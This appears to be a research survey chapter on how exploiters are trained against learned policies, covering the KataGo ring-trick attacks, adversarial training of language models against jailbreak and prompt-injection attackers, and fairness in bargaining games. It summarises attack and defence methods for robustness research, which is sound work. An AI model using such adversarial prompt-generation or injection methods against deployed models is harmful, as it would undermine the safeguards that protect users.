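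*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that when Gleave and colleagues retrained a policy against a finished exploiter, the policy learned to resist that exploiter, but repeating the attack produced a new one that beat the retrained policy. The retrained policy also did worse against normal opponents. Guo and colleagues retrained policies in the same way but tested them only against exploiters of the original policies, so their results don't show whether new exploiters would have succeeded.

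Czempin and Gleave suspected that training against a single exploiter was too narrow. They trained a policy against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting points, alternating between training the opponents and training the policy. They then froze the policy and trained new exploiters against it for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the policy had trained.

In Laser Tag, where two players score by tagging each other with a light beam, exploiters overtook ordinary self-play policies after fewer than 15 million training steps on average. Against policies trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many steps, but they still got ahead on average if they kept training. The policy and its 80 opponents each trained for 25 million steps, so the defence used 2,025 million steps in total, while an exploiter needed about 30 million to defeat it.

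The second game, Simple Push, needed a much smaller population of opponents. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Training against two opponents made the watching player much harder to exploit, and training against 16 had no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows.

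Simple Push also shows how communication can create weaknesses. The researchers at first found no successful exploiter. They then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game or the scores. Ignoring the messages would be the best strategy, but with 50 possible messages, exploiters learned to beat the self-play policy. Agents that communicate in ordinary language receive far more varied messages than these.

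### Defending KataGo

KataGo shows that a program can play far worse against some strategies than it usually does. In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 after receiving a two-stone head start in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team had beaten an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. The expert had studied the games of the team's exploiter, which itself loses to human amateurs, and copied its method of capturing a ring-shaped group.

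From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the old exploiter won no games in a 50-game test against the retrained program. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the new version, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different form of the trick. KataGo's developers continued this training and added positions from newer exploiters, but Tseng and colleagues found further variants that worked.

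Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest exploiter and the exploiter against the improved KataGo for nine rounds. The final program usually beat all the earlier exploiters, but the ninth exploiter beat it in more than half of games at one standard setting.

The third defence was a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. It also lost to the ring trick, so the original network design can't be the only cause. The training method is a more likely cause, since all these programs learned through self-play.

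The last column of the table shows the exploiter's training computation as a share of the program's. The exploiter's total includes the computation used to train any earlier exploiter it started from.

| Program | Exploiter's wins when the program searches 4,096 positions per move | Exploiter's wins with more search | Exploiter's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million positions) | 10% |
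| After 5 months of ring positions | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| After 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| After 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds of exploiters | 59% | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The defended versions of KataGo lost less often than the original, so the training helped. Each version faced a different exploiter, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became weaker. The last figure is high because the transformer program had little training of its own.

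All the exploiters in the table used some form of the ring trick. A human player can defend against every form the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea.

### Later results outside games

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak point.

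Results for language models are more encouraging. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacker learns to write prompts that draw harmful answers from a defender, while the defender learns to resist. The researchers then tested the defender against three established attack methods that it had not faced in training and that adapt to the model they target. For one Qwen model, the training reduced these methods' success rates from 45–62% to 7–25%.

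*GPT-Red* (2026) applies similar training to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. The attacker kept finding new tactics as the defender learned to block the old ones, and the defender steadily improved at resisting attacks in separate evaluations. This is good evidence that the defence extends beyond the attacks used in training, but a new attacker trained against the final defender would be a harder test.

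### Best Response Shaping

In a competitive game, a policy loses nothing by treating every opponent as an enemy. A cooperative policy also has to work well with partners that don't exploit it, and training against exploiters can make it worse at this.

Aghajohari and colleagues ran into this problem with Best Response Shaping, whose agents had given a tree-search opponent no reason to cheat in the Coin Game. The method repeats four steps:

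1. Train an exploiter, called the *detective*, to maximise its own payoff against recent versions of the agent. Small random changes to these versions add variety.

2. Show the detective how the current agent reacts. For each move the detective could make, simulate the next few steps of the game, with the detective playing at random after that move. The average payoffs indicate, for example, whether the agent retaliates when the detective takes its coin.

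3. Let the agent play against the detective, and adjust the agent to increase its own payoff. The adjustment takes into account how a change in the agent would alter the detective's moves.

4. Let the agent play against a copy of itself, and adjust it to increase its payoff there too.

The adjustment in step 3 follows the average, over many games, of

R × Σ_t [∇ log π(a_t) + ∇ log D(b_t | π)]

Here R is the agent's total payoff, π(a_t) is the probability of the agent's move at time t, and D(b_t | π) is the probability of the detective's move at time t, given the agent's policy. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the agent's network that would most quickly increase the quantity that follows the symbol.

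The first term is ordinary policy-gradient learning. The second term reinforces whatever in the agent's policy led the detective to move as it did in those games. Suppose the detective leaves the agent's coins alone because the simulations show that the agent would retaliate. The second term then strengthens the tendency to retaliate, even if the agent never had to retaliate in that game. With an ordinary opponent, whose moves don't depend directly on the agent's policy, the second term would be zero.

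Step 4 makes the agent cooperative. In a symmetric game, two copies of an agent earn the same on average, so training an agent to do well against its copy has the same effect as training it to increase their combined payoff.

Aghajohari and colleagues tested removing step 4 in a six-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the M-FOS experiments (−1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator if only one defects). For this small game, the detective searched through all its possible moves instead of using a neural network. Agents trained with all four steps learned tit-for-tat. Agents trained without step 4 learned to defect in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move.

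Opening with a defection makes sense against a detective that plays a best response. The detective's best response to both tit-for-tat and the strategy that defects first is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last. Tit-for-tat then scores −8, and the strategy that defects first scores −7. But two copies of tit-for-tat playing each other score −6 each, while two copies of the other strategy defect throughout and score −12 each.

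Agents trained without step 4 behaved even worse when the researchers calculated the updates exactly instead of estimating them from sampled games. They learned a form of extortion, defecting as much as they could while still leaving cooperation as their partner's best response. The Coin Game agents trained without self-play behaved similarly.

### Rational Policy Gradient

The detective tries to earn as much as possible. An exploiter rewarded for harming its partner creates a different problem, especially if the two players share a goal. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The second player can also wreck the game, which gives both players −1. An exploiter trained to minimise its partner's payoff will wreck the game every time. The partner can't learn anything from this, because it gets −1 whatever it chooses.

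Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, avoid such sabotage by requiring the exploiter to be rational, meaning that its strategy must be a best response to at least one strategy a partner could play. This rules out wrecking the game, which is never a best response, but allows going right, which is the best response to a partner who goes right.

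If the agent in training always goes left, a rational exploiter can go right and hold its score to 0. The agent can improve by going right more often, until it chooses each side half the time and earns 0.5 on average against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game, requiring the exploiter to be rational makes no difference, because the strategy that hurts the agent most is also a best response to it.

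The method enforces this requirement with a third agent, the *manipulator*:

1. The exploiter trains to maximise its own reward, mostly with the manipulator as its partner, so it has no incentive to sabotage the game.

2. The software simulates how the exploiter would learn from the manipulator's behaviour, and how the updated exploiter would then affect the tested policy.

3. The manipulator changes its behaviour to steer the exploiter towards strategies that the tested policy handles badly. This is a form of opponent shaping.

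4. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the exploiter.

Lauffer and colleagues used the method to test a policy in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a rational exploiter. The policy relied on both cooks moving around the kitchen clockwise, and the exploiter went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. A cook who goes anticlockwise could do well with a suitable partner, so this failure is more informative than one caused by deliberate sabotage.

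They also compared policies in a game where two players, who can't see each other's position, score by collecting coins of the same colour. One kind of rational exploiter tried to minimise the tested policy's score. Another looked for behaviour that a second agent could handle well but the tested policy could not, a difference in performance called *regret*.

| How the tested policy trained | Score in training | With a saboteur | With an exploiter that minimises its score | With an exploiter that maximises its regret |
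|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against score-minimising exploiters | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against regret-maximising exploiters | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The saboteur reduced every policy's score to 0, so its results couldn't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. The regret-maximising exploiter exposed a weakness in the self-play policy that the score-minimising one almost completely missed. Training against either kind of rational exploiter protected a policy fairly well from the other kind, which suggests that the policies learned more than how to beat their training partners.

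However, the rationality requirement doesn't prevent exploitation in social dilemmas. Constant defection is a best response to constant cooperation, so a rational exploiter may defect against everyone. The training can even teach an agent to submit. In the game of chicken, each player gets 0 if both give way and −10 if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. The exploiter learned never to give way, and the agent learned to always give way. The agent therefore avoids the −10 but gets −1, while the exploiter gets 1.

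Lauffer and colleagues ran most of their experiments in games where both players want the same result, so the findings provide little evidence about conditional cooperators. The method also slows training, by a factor of about three in one comparison, and doesn't guarantee that the exploiter will end up rational.

### How much effort an exploit takes

A defence that can't stop every exploit may still increase the computation needed to find one. Tseng and colleagues measure this as the least computation needed to train an exploiter that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the tested policy. They also express it as a fraction of the computation used to train the policy.

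The effort spent training a successful exploiter is an upper bound on the effort needed to exploit the policy, because a better method might find an exploit with less. The exploiter's gain is a lower bound on the largest possible gain, so poor exploiters make a policy look safer on both measures.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an exploiter never needs more training than the tested policy received to win half its games, because a copy of the policy would do that well. A social dilemma has no such limit on the training needed to find an exploit, because a copy of a good conditional cooperator just cooperates, and there may be no exploit to find. A tester would therefore choose a minimum gain, such as 0.1 points a round, and record how much training the exploiter needs to reach it.

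The protection depends on how many positions the policy searches per move and how much computation the exploiter uses. After KataGo's nine-round defence, a new exploiter won over 60% of games after 500 processor-days when KataGo searched 256 positions per move. When KataGo searched 4,096, the same exploiter won only 4% after 1,401 processor-days. The ninth exploiter won 59% at that setting, but it took 7,337 processor-days, more than three times what the original exploit had required.

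An attacker who already has one exploiter can need far less computation to train the next. The exploiter that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 processor-days in total, but 3,378 of those went into an earlier exploiter from which it started. Anyone who already had the earlier one needed only 293 more, less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Making new exploits take more training to learn can still be worthwhile. Czempin and Gleave point out that developers who offer a policy through an online service can limit how many games an attacker plays against it. If an exploit takes 30 million steps to learn instead of 15 million, a limit of 20 million steps might prevent the attacker from learning it.

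### Why the final test needs new exploiters

A policy's record against the exploiters it trained against is a poor guide to its safety. After the nine-round defence, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the exploiters from its training, but two new exploiters won 81% and 91% of their games against KataGo when it searched 512 positions per move.

The final test should therefore use exploiters trained after the policy is finished, as Piche and colleagues did with their Advantage Alignment agents. If developers use one of these exploiters to improve the policy, they need a new one for the next test. Changing only the random seed may not make the new exploiter different enough, as the two kinds of rational exploiter showed. Aghajohari and colleagues trained their Coin Game agents with a neural-network detective but tested them with tree search, which makes their result more convincing.

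Developers also need to test a cooperative policy with copies of itself and with honest partners after each round of retraining. Otherwise, they might mistake a policy that has stopped cooperating for one that has become safer.

Finding exploits will probably continue to take more computation than training a policy to resist them. In the nine-round defence, training the exploiters took 18 times as much as training KataGo.

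## When is a gain made against a cooperator exploitation?

A player that earns more than it would have by cooperating is not necessarily exploiting its partner. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, so a tester knows what baseline to use. Many other games have several cooperative outcomes that split the benefit differently, and a player that insists on one of them may just have a different idea of fairness.

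Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call such games *bargaining problems*. *Normative disagreement* arises when developers train their agents separately to follow different principles for choosing among the cooperative outcomes. A *welfare function* expresses such a principle by giving every outcome a score. Three common ones are:

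- utilitarian: the sum of the players' payoffs;
- egalitarian: the payoff of the worst-off player;
- Nash: the product of the players' payoffs, each measured from what that player gets if they fail to agree.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all three standards of fairness rank mutual cooperation above one-sided defection, so a player who gains by defecting can't defend the result as fair under any of them.

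### Bach or Stravinsky

Two players, Row and Column, want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1, written (4, 1). If both choose Stravinsky, they get (2, 2), and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total (5 against 4), and Stravinsky is better for the worst-off player (2 against 1). Choosing between the two concerts by tossing a coin that both can see gives an average of (3, 1.5), which has the highest Nash product, 4.5.

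Suppose they play repeatedly and a tester trains Column as an exploiter. A flexible Row copies Column's last choice, so Column learns to choose Stravinsky every time and earns 2 a round after the first. A stubborn Row always chooses Bach, so Column can earn at most 1 a round. If the tester takes (4, 1) as the cooperative baseline, Column gains 1 a round against the flexible Row and nothing against the stubborn one. The test therefore rates the stubborn Row as safer, although that Row would get nothing with a Column who insisted on Stravinsky.

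The size of the gain depends on the baseline:

| Cooperative baseline | Column's gain from (2, 2) | Row's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), highest total | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 1.5), highest Nash product | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 2), best for the worst-off player | 0 | 0 |

The payoff gap doesn't determine whether a gain is exploitation. The gap is zero at (2, 2), while at (4, 1) Row is 3 points ahead without having cheated anyone. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) warns that when players' roles differ, training methods that penalise unequal rewards can punish agents that are cooperating fully. It proposes measuring each agent's reward on its own scale from defection to cooperation before comparing agents.

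Some demands are easier to judge, as in Stastny and colleagues' example of a game with possible agreements of (15, 10) and (1, 11). A column player who insists on the second gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 14. No *impartial* welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player gets which payoff, ranks that outcome higher. A tester can reasonably call this gain exploitation, but not the gain from insisting on (2, 2) in Bach or Stravinsky.

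### Pairing agents that trained separately

Stastny and colleagues tested how much normative disagreement matters by training agents separately and then pairing them. They used the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious form of cooperation, and two bargaining games. The bargaining games were the repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky above and a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. In the new Coin Game, the players must step onto a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the other player sometimes takes a Disagreement coin.

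The agents learned with LOLA or with a version of amTFT that can pursue any chosen welfare function. In the two ordinary social dilemmas, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but in Bach or Stravinsky different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate with each other.

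The researchers then gave amTFT a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the partner appears to be following a different function, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only what it still judges to be defection. The table shows pairs' scores in the new Coin Game. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions.

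| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts highest total only | Player 2 accepts low inequality only | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Low inequality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making player 2 flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91. When the players swapped principles, they scored 0.92, probably because of their roles. If player 2 benefits less from the Cooperation coins, it will take Disagreement coins when it cares about inequality, and a player 1 who cares only about the total will punish it. With the principles swapped, player 1 would tolerate Disagreement coins that player 2 never tries to take.

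The drawback of flexibility is that an agent that accepts either principle ends up following the one its partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. They support it with argument and with results from fixed partners, but they did not train an exploiter against the flexible agents. A trained exploiter might have gained more, for example by acting as if it held whichever welfare function suited it at the time.

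### How far an agent can bend

Bach or Stravinsky illustrates the general argument for the trade-off. Suppose one pair of policies sustains (4, 1) in equilibrium and another sustains (2, 2). If Row's policy from the first pair plays Column's policy from the second, Column can't earn more than 1. Otherwise, Column could gain by switching to that policy in the first pair, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Row can't earn more than 2. A Row policy that gives an insistent Column more than 1 is therefore exploitable.

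Under this limit, an agent can still do something between giving in and refusing outright. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the partner also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose the agent considers (12, 12) fair, with its own payoff listed first, its partner considers (11, 13) fair, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. Accepting (11, 13) would reward partners for claiming a skewed idea of fairness. The agent can avoid this by accepting (10, 11) instead, which gives the partner less than the 12 it could have had but still leaves both better off than if they had failed to agree.

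Row can apply this rule by choosing Bach as long as Column does, but choosing Stravinsky with probability 0.45 after any round in which Column chose Stravinsky. If Column always insists on Stravinsky, it averages 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would get by accepting Bach, so an exploiter gains nothing by insisting. A partner who sincerely disagrees gets 0.9 instead of 0, and Row also gets more than 0.

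One reply to Yudkowsky proposes giving each player what the other considers its fair share. In the first example this would give (11, 12), which is better for both players than (10, 11). In Bach or Stravinsky it would give (2, 1), which is the limit derived above. With a shared random signal, the players could reach (2, 1) by going to Bach together a third of the time, to Stravinsky together a third, and to different concerts otherwise. Another commenter objects that a partner would then lose nothing by insisting, so even slight noise or spite could lead it to insist. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this with its small penalty.

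Agents that can inspect each other's strategies may be able to do as well without agreeing on what is fair. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) describes strategies that, if everyone adopts them, guarantee each player at least its least preferred deal, which here is 2 for Row and 1 for Column. But players may demand more once failure harms them less. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), therefore considers requiring that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not its partner joins such a scheme. How to verify that an agent meets this requirement is still an open problem.

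### Attempts to measure the trade-off

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents LAFF, an algorithm with an adjustable standard of fairness. LAFF searches for a best response to its partner. If its average reward stays too far below a threshold, it switches to enforcing a more equal deal by punishing departures from it. A higher threshold makes LAFF harder to exploit but less accommodating to its partners.

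LAFF played seven other algorithms in 11 games with payoffs between 0 and 1. These included an ordinary Q-learner and Bully, which sticks to the deal that is best for itself and punishes opponents that don't go along with it. The table compares each tested policy's results against Bully with its results against a copy of itself.

| Tested policy | With a copy: policy, partner | With Bully: policy, Bully | Bully's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
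|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.61 | −0.13 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

LAFF loses more to Bully than the Q-learner does, but it makes bullying unprofitable. When each algorithm faced the opponent in the pool that earned the most against it, Bully scored highest, with 0.91 to LAFF's 0.77. But two Bullies earned only 0.48 and 0.44 when they played each other. These best responses came from a pool of eight algorithms, so an exploiter trained specifically against any of the eight might do better.

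DiGiovanni and Tewari note that a fixed threshold can stop LAFF from cooperating with partners who follow another reasonable standard. LAFF also punishes partners who give it a poor deal even when those partners do badly themselves. Yudkowsky's rule shows that this punishment is unnecessary.

Recent work on language models mostly measures one side of the trade-off at a time. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) is an exception. It tests both whether agents keep contracts with cooperative partners and how they respond to a partner that breaks its contract immediately. The agents retaliated in 89.5–100% of the relevant games, although Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 points as a supplier before it withdrew. The agents also often broke contracts with cooperative partners. Mukobi and colleagues found the opposite weakness in Welfare Diplomacy. GPT-4 agents had the highest Nash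 welfare of the models tested when they played copies of themselves, but they didn't deter an exploiter.

Mixed pairs of language models don't always do worse than matched ones. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that in negotiations with strongly conflicting goals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8%, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played a copy of itself. Stastny and colleagues' agents could not talk and pursued fixed welfare functions, which may explain the different result. But joint efficiency doesn't show who conceded. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents can reach similar totals through very different behaviour: language models accepted most offers, while agents that calculated their expected gains often refused. A model that accepts most offers may be easy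 to exploit even if its negotiations produce a high total.

### How much exploitability is acceptable?

Minimising the exploiter's gain makes sense if opponents will search hard for weaknesses, because they have a reason to keep using any profitable exploit. But always-defect passes this test perfectly, since no opponent can earn more than 1 a round against it in the prisoner's dilemma. Too much caution can also prevent cooperation that would have worked. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) shows that a player who correctly believes its partners will support cooperation may still fail to cooperate if it doesn't trust that belief enough.

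Requiring a policy to do well with copies of itself would rule out always-defect, but a stubborn Row would still do well with a Column trained alongside it, so a tester also needs cooperative partners from separate training runs, preferably with different welfare functions. Another check is the score in *SODE* (2026), which subtracts a model's rate of cooperation with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones and would give always-defect a zero.

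Another option is to cap the loss. A policy can then risk a few points to find out whether a partner will cooperate, much as amTFT tolerates small offences before it retaliates. However, an opponent that can return under new names can collect the permitted loss each time. A policy allowed to lose 5 points to each partner could lose 5,000 points over 1,000 such visits. A cap can also favour the wrong policy. With a limit of 0.2 in DiGiovanni and Tewari's games, the Q-learner would pass and LAFF would fail, although only the Q-learner makes bullying profitable.

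The remaining approach weighs exploitability against cooperation with the partners a policy is likely to meet. In Bach or Stravinsky, some Columns may always accept Bach, some may always insist on Stravinsky, and others may adapt to Row. Ignoring the first round, a stubborn Row earns 4 from the adapters and nothing from the insisters, while a flexible Row earns 2 from each. A stubborn Row therefore does better than a flexible one only if adapters outnumber insisters. The table gives Row's average payoff when 60% of partners always accept Bach.

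| Row's policy | 30% adapt, 10% insist | 10% adapt, 30% insist |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses Bach | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| Copies Column's last choice | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Gives in 45% of the time | 3.69 | 3.07 |

But developers seldom know these proportions, and the proportions can change in response to the policies in use. When Tewolde and colleagues let successful language models spread in one-off social dilemmas, with no repetition or other support for cooperation, more cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out. Testing what kind of partner one has can also end cooperation. DiGiovanni and Tewari point out that no algorithm can guarantee a best response to a partner who may be playing either grim trigger or always-cooperate, because the only way to tell them apart is to defect, and grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting forever.

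Weighing the likely partners is still the best of these approaches, provided that they include some who adapt to exploit the policy. It counts the loss from refusing honest partners, which the other two ignore. It also shows that Row need not be completely stubborn in this game. Row earns as much by giving in 45% of the time as by always choosing Bach when partners accept or adapt, and earns more when they insist.
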